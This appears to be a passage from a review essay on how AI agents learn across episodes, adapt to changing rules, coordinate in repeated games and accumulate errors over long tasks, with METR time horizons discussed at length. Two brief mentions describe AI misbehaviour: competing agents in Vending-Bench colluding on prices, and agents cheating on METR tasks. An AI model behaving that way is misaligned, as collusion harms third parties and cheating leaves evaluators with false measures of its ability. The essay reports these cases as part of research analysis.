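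*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this evidence for recent models. In its tasks, the agent sees cases from a setting such as healthcare or cybersecurity and picks one of four actions, ordered by how strongly they intervene. A hidden rule determines the best action from a few of the case's measurements. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well each action would do. Partway through, the rule changes without notice, so that one relevant measurement is replaced and the effect of another is reversed.

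Random choices score 0 on average and perfect choices score 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53. The other five models scored below 40. DeepSeek scored lower than Gemini even though it tried more test cases, an average of 113 against 88, and did more re-checking after the change. The models differed more clearly in how well they identified what had changed. On a 0-to-100 measure of this, Gemini scored 64, GPT-6 Sol 48 and DeepSeek 45, while GPT-6 Luna, which had an overall score of 35, scored 10.

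When the experimenters kept the rule fixed, scores rose by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 for DeepSeek. The weakest models gained less than a point, presumably because they had never learned the first rule and so lost little when it changed. A small drop after a change therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent adapted.

Past cases normally disappeared from the agent's context, leaving only their payoffs and the agent's own test results. When the experimenters left the cases visible, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. Like Gemma 2, the agents seem to have had more trouble gathering evidence than interpreting it. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse with the extra evidence, and it also cut back its own testing more than any other model.

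### When the feedback is another player's behaviour

In a repeated game, the best response depends on how the opponent behaves. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, ten rounds of cooperation earn the agent 30 points and ten rounds of defection earn 14. Against an opponent that always defects, ten rounds of cooperation earn nothing and ten rounds of defection earn 10. The agent has to infer from the opponent's moves which kind of player it is facing.

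In the "battle of the sexes", two players prefer different options, but both get nothing unless they choose the same one. If a match gives 3 to the player who prefers that option and 2 to the other, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 per round.

Akata and colleagues tested language models on games like these in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025). According to a summary in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), the models did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but often coordinated inefficiently in the battle of the sexes. Cooperation between agents can also harm other people, as when competing agents in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, agreed on prices.

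Maini and colleagues studied coordination in larger groups. Each player picks a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players cannot communicate or see each other's numbers. In half the games they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in the other half they also learn by how much. A game lasts at most 15 rounds. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash played in groups of 2 to 17, with the results of all earlier rounds and games in their context. The human results used for comparison came from a 2011 study, and the model groups matched its group sizes and targets.

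Human groups learned from one game to the next. With directional feedback, which gave only the direction of the error, they needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game (95% interval 0.43 to 1.34), or about 3.6 fewer by the fifth game. With numerical feedback, which also gave the size of the error, they needed 0.57 fewer rounds with each game (0.04 to 1.12). The models' average change under directional feedback ranged from 0.39 fewer rounds with each game to 0.31 more, and every interval included zero. Under numerical feedback, Gemini with step-by-step reasoning got clearly worse, needing 0.89 more rounds with each game.

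In groups of two or three with directional feedback, every model setup still solved the games faster than humans on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 6.7 rounds, while humans needed 9.3. A group that starts well has less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference in learning. But this cannot explain the difference in large groups with numerical feedback, where Llama without step-by-step reasoning used all 15 rounds in every game and so had plenty of room to improve.

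In the numerical games, the players' changes should add up to the correction the group needs. If the total is 25 too low, the players should add 25 between them. If each of three players adds 25, the total ends up 50 too high. Human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, and model groups about 139%. If each group followed its average exactly, an error of 25 would shrink to 5.8 and then 1.4 for humans, while for models it would become 9.7 in the other direction and then 3.7. Both would approach the target, so average overreaction explains the models' slower progress but not the games that never settled.

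Part of the remaining problem was that the models kept changing their numbers. Some people kept the same number for a whole numerical game, which gave the others a steadier total to work with. The share who did so rose from 4% in small groups to 19% in large ones, but no model player ever did. When Maini and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often, groups generally did best at intermediate levels of training. The total swings back and forth if everybody keeps changing, but somebody has to change for the error to shrink.

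### Revising after a loss

In *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure excessive revision directly by having 12 models play three games: tower defence, a card battle and a turn-based fight between characters with elemental powers. In each round, the model submits a complete strategy within a budget, a simulator plays it out by fixed rules, and the model learns whether it won. The paper gives the total as 4,320 rounds in one place and 4,752 in another. Yuan and colleagues didn't calculate the best strategy for each situation, so the results show whether a revision worked but not whether it was the best one possible.

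The "over-correction risk rate" is the share of times a model submits a new strategy immediately after negative feedback. The correction success rate is the share of revisions that turn a loss into a win or remove a rule violation. The table gives both rates for six of the models, averaged over the three games.

| Model | Games won (%) | Over-correction risk rate (%) | Correction success rate (%) |
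|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 24.5 | 78.6 |
| o3 | 74.2 | 40.0 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.5 | 77.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-Max | 30.5 | 48.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-Plus | 25.6 | 81.6 | 24.3 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that precise revision matters more than frequent revision. That may be true, but calling the measure "over-correction" presumes that the changes it counts are excessive. The rate includes every change of strategy after a setback, even sensible ones, so an agent that fixed each losing strategy perfectly would score 100%.

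The statistical link is also fragile. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rates is −0.51, with a p-value of 0.093 (the results section gives the correlation as −0.34). Without o3 and o3-mini, it shrinks to about −0.04, so among the other ten, models that revised more often were hardly any worse at revising. The over-correction rate for o3-mini is itself uncertain, since the text gives it as 49.3% rather than 24.5%.

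Correction success doesn't separate skill at revising from general strength. For 11 of the 12 models, it is within 10 percentage points of the share of games the model won overall. A model that wins three games in four will usually win the game after a loss, whether or not it learned anything from losing. An experimenter could separate the two by having the model replay its losing strategy against the same opponent in some cases and revise it in others, then comparing the results.

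## Learning over repeated plays of unfamiliar games

Experimenters can test whether an agent learns across episodes by having it play a whole game several times while the harness saves something from each episode, such as the full record or a page of notes. If scores rise, the cause may be luck, the extra attempts, or knowledge the model already had.

Standard Minesweeper tricks appear all over the internet, so a language model has almost certainly seen them in training. If an agent loses its first game and wins its second with one of those tricks, the loss may only have prompted it to use something it already knew. The win would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent would handle a game nobody has written about.

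For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately counterintuitive. In an office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and must work out his tastes from which ones he accepts or rejects. The agent sees a goal, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, but not the rules. Because everything is text, scores don't depend on how well a model interprets images, as they can in ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark of unfamiliar games.

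Ten of the games are fixed, so the same map or set of recipes returns in every episode. The other ten are re-shuffled, so each episode has new guests, menus or bosses but the same underlying rule. Agents play 15 of the games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten. They complete three trials, starting each with no memory of the others. Each of the five hardest games counts three times as much as each of the other 15, so the two groups have equal weight in the overall average.

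### Measuring improvement

Li and colleagues put the games on one scale by dividing each score by a reference score and multiplying by 100. The reference is the exact best possible score in 14 games and an estimate of it in four. Those four carry a third of the total weight, so an overall score of 80 is only roughly 80% of the best possible.

They then calculate four measures for each game. Max is the highest score in each trial, averaged over the trials, so peaks of 40, 60 and 80 give a Max of 60. Mean is the average over all episodes. Learning Gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few, using two at each end of a five-episode game and three at each end of a ten-episode game. Learning Slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores. For five episodes with scores y_1 to y_5, this works out as

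(−2y_1 − y_2 + y_4 + 2y_5) / 10.

The table applies the measures to three invented agents.

| Scores | Max | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 50, 60 | 60 | 42 | 30 | 10 |
| 20, 60, 60, 60, 20 | 60 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 8 |

The agent that fell back to 20 had found something that worked and then lost it. Max and Mean don't show this, since both are at least as high for that agent as for the one that climbed steadily to 60. Gain and slope do, but they favor agents that start badly. The agent that reached 60 in its second episode and stayed there learned fastest, yet its gain is lower than the steady climber's because the second episode is counted in its starting score. An agent that played perfectly from the first episode would have a gain of zero.

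### Which models improved

Li and colleagues tested eleven models in OpenCode, a coding harness that gives the model a command line and files. Six of the models appear below.

| Model | Max | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
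| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Opus 5.5 performed best and Qwen improved most, but the trials varied too much to be sure that Qwen's improvement was the largest. Qwen gained 2.2 points more than Opus 5.5, and that difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which I calculated from the published spread across trials. Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra on Max is also uncertain, at 3.9 points with a standard error of about 3.5. Its lead over the older Opus 5 is more certain, at 5.6 points with a standard error of about 2.2.

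Records from Poisoner show the difference between strong and weak learners. In one trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and found that sourness didn't matter. After he accepted a dish that wasn't hot, it also ruled out temperature and then tested saltiness.

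### What the agents carried forward

Li and colleagues also compared, on Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, six preset methods of handling experience. The control discards everything between episodes, and a second method puts the complete histories of earlier episodes into the context. Reflexion turns those histories into reflections, EvoTest into revised prompts, ReasoningBank into lessons, and Agent Workflow Memory into workflows. Each cell gives Max and then gain.

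| Method | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.7, +0.3 | 53.4, −5.1 | 48.7, −0.1 |
| Full histories | 63.3, +16.9 | 60.9, +11.4 | 48.7, +5.9 |
| Reflexion | 61.6, +14.8 | 64.8, +11.6 | 53.5, +3.6 |
| EvoTest | 62.4, +1.8 | 66.1, +9.4 | 47.5, +7.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9, +8.3 | 60.2, +12.3 | 51.9, −0.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1, +4.8 | 50.7, +0.7 | 47.0, −2.9 |

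The control measures the effect of repetition without learning. Its gains are near zero with Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini, so the larger gains in the table probably come from what the agents carried forward from earlier episodes. The control's peak scores are still around 50, so a high Max alone is not evidence of learning between episodes.

Without memory, Opus 5 got worse over the episodes, mostly in the re-shuffled games, where its gain was −6.3. It carried over no lessons from earlier episodes that could have misled it. The later menus and guest lists may have been harder for it. If so, the gains in those games understate how much the other agents learned.

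With Kimi K3, full histories came first on Max, gain and slope, and tied with EvoTest on Mean. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the best Max and Mean, ReasoningBank the largest gain, and Reflexion the steepest slope. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between trials. Averaged over the three models, full histories led on Mean, gain and slope, while Reflexion led on Max. The data support the claim that a complete record is hard to beat, but not the claim that summaries are generally harmful.

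Li and colleagues suggest that summaries can turn a partial understanding into a rule that the agent keeps following in later episodes. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems, an Opus 5 agent using EvoTest tried one combination of higher-level gems and got worthless slag. Its next prompts included an instruction never to try other combinations of higher-level gems, one of which would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791.

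This is a clear case of a bad lesson, but it doesn't explain the overall results. With Kimi K3, EvoTest scored far higher in GemForge than full histories did, with a Max of 81.8 against 28.6. An Opus 5 agent in OpenCode also gave up on new combinations after a failure and then repeated a plan worth 426 points, even though its earlier plays remained available to it.

Knowing the rules didn't guarantee a good plan. In Haunted Inn, players must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. One Opus 5 agent had recorded the relevant taboos but filled rooms as guests arrived, which left no safe room for the last guest. In the next episode, it kept rooms free for guests with fewer options. Its score rose only from 100 to 115, and the guests were different, so the new plan is better evidence of learning than the score.

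### The harness again

With the two stronger models, OpenCode beat all six preset methods on peak score. Kimi K3 reached 68.5 in OpenCode against 63.3 with the best preset method, and Opus 5 reached 74.5 against 66.1. The preset methods call the model once per move and update the memory at fixed points, whereas in OpenCode the model decides when to reread earlier feedback, run a calculation or test a plan.

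Some of OpenCode's advantage probably comes from better tools rather than better memory. In Model Auditor, players probe an unknown machine and then predict its outputs. Opus 5 wrote a program to search for the machine's coefficients, then used algebra to check whether its answer was the only one that fitted. It scored 100 in both episodes where it did this.

By contrast, GPT-5 Mini had a lower Max in OpenCode (34.0) than with any preset method, including no memory (48.7). But its gain in OpenCode (9.2) was higher than with any of those methods, so choosing a harness by improvement alone would mean choosing the one in which this model played worst.

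Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did even better in their developers' own harnesses. Opus 5 rose from 74.5 in OpenCode to 81.8 in Claude Code, and its gain rose from 21.3 to 27.1. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex. In Claude Code, Opus 5 scored higher on all four measures than any model in OpenCode, including the newer Opus 5.5, which it beat only narrowly on Max. Li and colleagues attribute these results partly to training, since Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to work in their own harnesses.

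### How people did

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Li and colleagues don't report the total number of students across all the games. The students used the same interface as the agents, without AI tools or code, and could earn extra money for the highest scores.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that some people found strategies that agents missed, while the typical player did worse than most agents. Averaged over everyone, the human Max was 43.6 and the gain was 10.4. Of the 31 combinations of model and method, 30 had a Max above 43.6. The best human results in each game had an average Max of 84.3, higher than any agent's. But Li and colleagues chose these players for their peak scores after seeing the results, while each agent's figure is an average over three trials. Even if 25 players had equal skill and their scores differed only by luck, following a bell curve,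 the best would score about two standard deviations above the average.

The best human players may also have explored more than the agents. In fixed games, the top three people's action sequences had an average overlap of 0.54 between consecutive episodes, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.66 for Opus 5 with the six preset methods. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and agents did so 52 times out of 238 (22%). This difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favours people, because players chosen for high peak scores are more likely to have set new records, and the agents included the version with no memory.

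People sometimes stopped investigating. In Model Auditor, one of the two best human players made 40 probes in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. The other stopped probing after two episodes. Agents did better in this game and in others that needed exact calculation or a long sequence of steps, while the best human players did better in GemForge.

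### When the situation changes and the rule doesn't

An agent can improve in a fixed game by remembering which moves worked. To see how much of an agent's learning carries over to new situations, Li and colleagues ran the re-shuffled games for ten episodes in two versions, one where the situation changed each episode and one where the first situation repeated.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope of the nine systems when the situation repeated, at 4.90 points per episode, but its slope was only 2.23 when the situation changed. Opus 5's slope fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen's rose slightly, from 3.16 to 3.57. A test that used only repeated situations would have ranked Sonnet 5 above Opus 5 and Qwen, though both learned faster when the situation changed.

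Results from SynergyCorp, the game about winning over bosses, suggest why. By the tenth episode, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicated which approach would work. It used those clues on new bosses and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 started again by using actions to test each boss's preferences, and scored 67 on the same bosses. Gemini 3.5 Flash also used actions to find out which approach would work, and scored 84.

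### From greedy to far-sighted play

Scores can miss learning if a player makes better moves but still loses. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, therefore measured the quality of individual moves. They chose three games in which the obvious move is often a trap:

- In Four in a Row, a beginner extends or blocks the most visible line and may miss a threat that takes several moves to build.
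- In Othello on a 6×6 board, a beginner turns over as many discs as possible, which can leave few legal moves later.
- In CircleCat, the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge. A beginner blocks the cell nearest the cat, when a wall further away might close several exits at once.

For each position, a program assigns a value V to every legal move. It uses a strong solver for Four in a Row, a search five moves deep for Othello, and a score for how well a wall confines the cat in CircleCat. A softmax turns the values into shares that add up to 1:

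P(a) = e^(V(a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(V(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all legal moves b, and τ controls how strongly the shares favour the best move. Greedy Value Difference is the average of P(a) − P(g) over the player's turns, where a is the move that the player made and g is the greedy move. Greedy Trap Avoidance considers only positions where the best move beats the greedy one by at least a set margin. It is the share of those positions in which the player chose anything better than the greedy move.

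Suppose a position has three legal moves, worth 0, 1 and 2, the greedy move is the one worth 0, and τ is 1. The shares are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Choosing the best move adds 0.58 to the Greedy Value Difference total before averaging, the middle move adds 0.15, and the greedy move adds nothing. If the margin for a trap is 1, both non-greedy moves count as avoiding it. A player choosing at random would avoid this trap two times out of three, so a high avoidance rate doesn't by itself show foresight. A change in the rate over many games is better evidence.

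Guo and colleagues recruited 32 master's and doctoral students, who played 709 games in all. After removing incomplete or invalid sessions, they had data from 12 people for Four in a Row, 11 for Othello and 9 for CircleCat. Each person played at least 11 full games and reported no recent experience with the game. The researchers compared these players with agents using the self-improvement methods EvoTest, ReasoningBank, CEL and EvolveR. They collected 128 episodes from the agents and used 75 per game for the learning curves. They do not say which language model the agents used.

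The median human player moved away from greedy play within the first ten games. Measures specific to each game also suggest learning. All 12 people in Four in a Row chose the solver's best column more often by the end, and all 9 in the cat game got better at lengthening the cat's escape route. If improvement and decline were equally likely, results this uniform would occur less than once in 500 studies. The evidence is weaker in Othello, where mobility (how many legal moves a player keeps compared with the opponent) improved for 7 of 11 people. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 27% of the time.

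Agents sometimes improved for a while and then lost the gain, like the invented agent that fell back to 20. Their curves look more erratic than the human curve partly because the human curve is a median over 9 to 12 people, which smooths out individual ups and downs. But most people also improved individually on nearly every measure, so smoothing can't explain the whole difference.

The agents' records show that some gains didn't last because the agents couldn't apply what they had written. In its 50th game of Four in a Row, a CEL agent with a very long strategy text misjudged the board, chose a column that it said would win immediately, and lost. In CircleCat, another CEL agent had written that it should seal exits shared by several escape routes. But in two consecutive episodes, it waited until the cat was one step from the top edge, and the cat escaped through the same cell both times.

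Even when people's moves improved, they rarely won more often. Between players' first ten games and their last ten, the median human win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, and stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat. Three of the four agent methods won none of their first or last ten games. The fourth, EvolveR, won one of its first ten in both Four in a Row and CircleCat, but none of its last ten. Guo and colleagues are right that win rates are too insensitive to measure learning here. However, their evidence that people learned depends on the programs that scored the moves, and the solver used for Four in a Row is more objective than the hand-weighted score used for CircleCat.

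### Easier practice, harder tests

*Learn2Play Bench* changes the situation but keeps the rule. *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents practise under lenient conditions and tests them under strict ones. In Snake, a collision has no effect during practice but ends the game during a test. In Minesweeper, agents have two extra lives in practice and none in tests. An agent that learns to be careless in practice will therefore do worse in tests.

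Most of the seven games are familiar, so prior knowledge could affect the results more than in Learn2Play. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, played 30 practice episodes, with three test games at the start and after every third practice episode. The agents never saw their true scores, so they had to estimate the value of each move themselves. They carried forward either the raw history with those estimates or a summary of it.

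Neither form of memory was clearly better. Across 49 pairings of model and game, summaries produced more improvement in 25, raw histories produced more in 21, and the two tied in three. Summaries did better in five of the seven Tetris pairings, where a general rule such as keeping the surface flat helps a lot. Raw histories did better in four of the seven pairings each for Snake, Minesweeper and Plants vs. Zombies, where exact positions matter more.

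The measure of improvement depends heavily on the first test score, though. It adds up the amount by which later scores exceed the first, so a lucky first test can hide later improvement. In Snake, GPT-5.5 scored 14 on its first test with summaries, its best score of that run, and at most 11.3 on its first test with raw histories. The agent hadn't practiced before either test, so the gap was probably luck. By this measure, it did better with raw histories, even though its average score was 10.7 with summaries and 9.1 with raw histories.

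Agents that judged their own moves more accurately didn't improve more at the next test (correlation −0.01). This fits the earlier examples of agents that recognised a mistake and repeated it, but three test games measure progress too noisily to reveal a modest link.

*S3Gym* also reports training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the model's own practice games. On Trust Evolution, a game of repeated cooperation and cheating, its test score rose from 0 to a peak of 30. On Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 and stayed at exactly 6 for all 19 later checkpoints. The identical scores suggest that training had locked the model into one poor way of playing. A bad habit in the weights is harder to remove than a bad note, which can be deleted.

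### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues found large improvements with the strongest models, while Guo and colleagues found only unstable ones. Both teams tested EvoTest and ReasoningBank, so the choice of method can't explain all of the difference. The choice of model might explain much of it. In Learn2Play, ReasoningBank produced a gain of 12.3 with Opus 5 but a loss of 0.4 with GPT-5 Mini. Without knowing which model Guo and colleagues used, we can't say how much of the difference is due to the model.

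The games also reward different kinds of learning. A gem recipe works every time once an agent has found and recorded it. In Othello, "keep your options open" is good advice, but the agent has to work out what it means in each new position, against an opponent who responds to its moves. Better advice will help little if the agent can't reliably calculate the next board. The strongest agents in Learn2Play could write programs to do such calculations.

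A Learn2Play trial ends after five or ten episodes, so a gain that would fade by the twentieth would still count as a success. Guo and colleagues ran 75 episodes, which gives a better chance of catching such a loss. Their results cast doubt on whether the Learn2Play gains would last, but don't show that they would disappear, because the games and possibly the models were different.

Similar differences may explain EvoTest's mixed record. *EvoTest* (2025) reported beating every rival on every public text adventure it tested, and improving on the best competing prompt-evolution method by 38%. In Learn2Play, it had the best peak score among the preset methods with Opus 5, but with GPT-5 Mini it scored slightly lower than an agent with no memory. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of first and last games, it won nothing. Models may already know public adventures from training, which could help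 EvoTest write a useful prompt from a single transcript. Differences between the underlying models could also be responsible.

A direct test would be to have Opus 5 play 75 games of 6×6 Othello in Claude Code and to score its moves as Guo and colleagues did. If its play improved and stayed better, the earlier failures would seem specific to the agents tested. If its play improved and then got worse again, that would suggest even strong agents have trouble keeping a skill they can't write down as a fact.

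## Theory and tests of how errors and goal drift build up in long runs

An agent with a good strategy can still fail by making small mistakes in carrying it out. How much these mistakes harm a long run depends on how often the agent makes them and whether it can correct them. An agent may also carry out each step competently while drifting from its goal.

### Errors with and without recovery

In the simplest model, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the run. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

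n = ln s / ln p,

which gives 69 steps at 50% and 22 steps at 80%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the formula also has an encouraging side. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it doubles the 50% length to 138.

Most real mistakes don't ruin the whole run, though. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability 0.01 at each step while it is on track, and repairs the damage with probability 0.1 at each step while it is off track. After a few dozen steps, the chance that it is on track levels off at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the run lasts. The table compares this agent with one that can't recover from any error, and with one that can recover from all but 1 in 20.

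| Steps | No recovery | Every error repairable | One error in 20 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 87% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 91% | 73% |
| 2,000 | about 0% | 91% | 37% |

In a long run, a rare permanent error can matter more than many repairable ones. At the drinks stand, a bad price costs a few dollars a day until the agent corrects it, but running out of cash ends the business. Recovery also takes time. The agent in the middle column spends about 180 of its 2,000 steps off track.

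### METR's time horizon and the half-life idea

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and worked out how long each takes a skilled person. It then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

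S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and β controls how steeply that chance falls. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may need only five minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Both horizons were doubling about every seven months across successive models.

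Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that something like the no-recovery model might explain these curves. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a two-hour task a quarter of the time.

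If the risk is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the others. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, reasonably close to the measured 15 given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

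People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant risk of failure. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Under constant risk, they would complete only 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. But Ord notes that pooling people of different ability would also slow the decline, even if each person ran a constant risk.

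### Why the 80% horizon can be so short

Later results fit the constant-risk model worse. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so constant risk would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. Earlier AI models' 80% horizons were also shorter than predicted, at between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

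One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. An agent that has survived the first half hour has probably understood the assignment and got its tools working, so it is less likely to fail in the next half hour. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up his earlier hypothesis.

However, tasks of unequal difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout each task, but at every task length its half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Failures on the harder tasks bring its overall success rate below 80% even when tasks are short. It fails nearly all the harder tasks that take more than a few hours, while its success on the easier ones declines slowly with length. Its 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its 50% horizon 4 hours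 46 minutes, almost exactly what METR found for Opus 4.5, even though its risk never falls during a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant risk can produce the whole curve. If it is less than a quarter, tasks with rising risk can also produce the curve. The curve for Opus 4.5 therefore can't show whether the model's risk falls, stays level or rises as it works.

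Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths. If two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours, risk rises during a task, and if they are less likely, it falls. An analysis that Zhao cites found that requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, on average across models. Constant risk would shorten it by a factor of four, so this points towards rising risk.

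Zhao applied a statistical version of this test to two releases of METR's published run data. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of falling risk. In the original release, the results pointed to rising risk for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they did so for nine of the ten strongest models when the analysis included every task, but for none when it included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. If long tasks are instead harder per minute, the results could look the same. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

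### Long tasks and changing conditions

METR's newer horizons are much longer. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a revised suite of tasks and estimated 50% horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. Some estimates also depend heavily on how METR scores runs in which the agent cheated.

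In a 16-hour software task, the goal and requirements usually stay the same from start to finish. Ord notes that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no interaction with other agents, and have loose resource limits. An agent that breaks a program can often run it, see the error and try again, which makes recovery much easier. METR staff who read transcripts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information.

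The drinks stand never shows an error message when $3 stops being the right price, so an agent with a very long time horizon on software tasks could still charge $3 for months too long.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

To study execution without these complications, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needs no strategy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model has the plan and all the knowledge it needs from the start, and every turn is equally hard.

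Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without any written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of reaching turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so assuming constant accuracy was too optimistic. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

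A model's accuracy could decline over a long run because the text grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with correct ones or with a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But every model, including the largest, made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers.

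Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. A language model is trained to continue text plausibly, and after a history full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is plausible. People usually get better at a task with practice, but these models got worse, partly because their earlier mistakes were in their context. Over a long run, if earlier mistakes lowered the chance of repair in the recovery model from 0.1 to 0.02 per step, the agent would be on track 67% of the time instead of 91%.

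By contrast, Qwen3 models that were trained to reason before answering, and had this "thinking" switched on, were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, and the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue earlier patterns. For models without thinking, deleting the earlier history also helped, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

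Deleting history is an easy remedy when only the current total matters. An agent that runs a business can't do the same, because the record of its mistakes also shows what it has learned. Reflexion deliberately puts past mistakes into the context, but it labels them as mistakes, while the wrong sums in the history are unlabeled. The labels may be why Reflexion can help.

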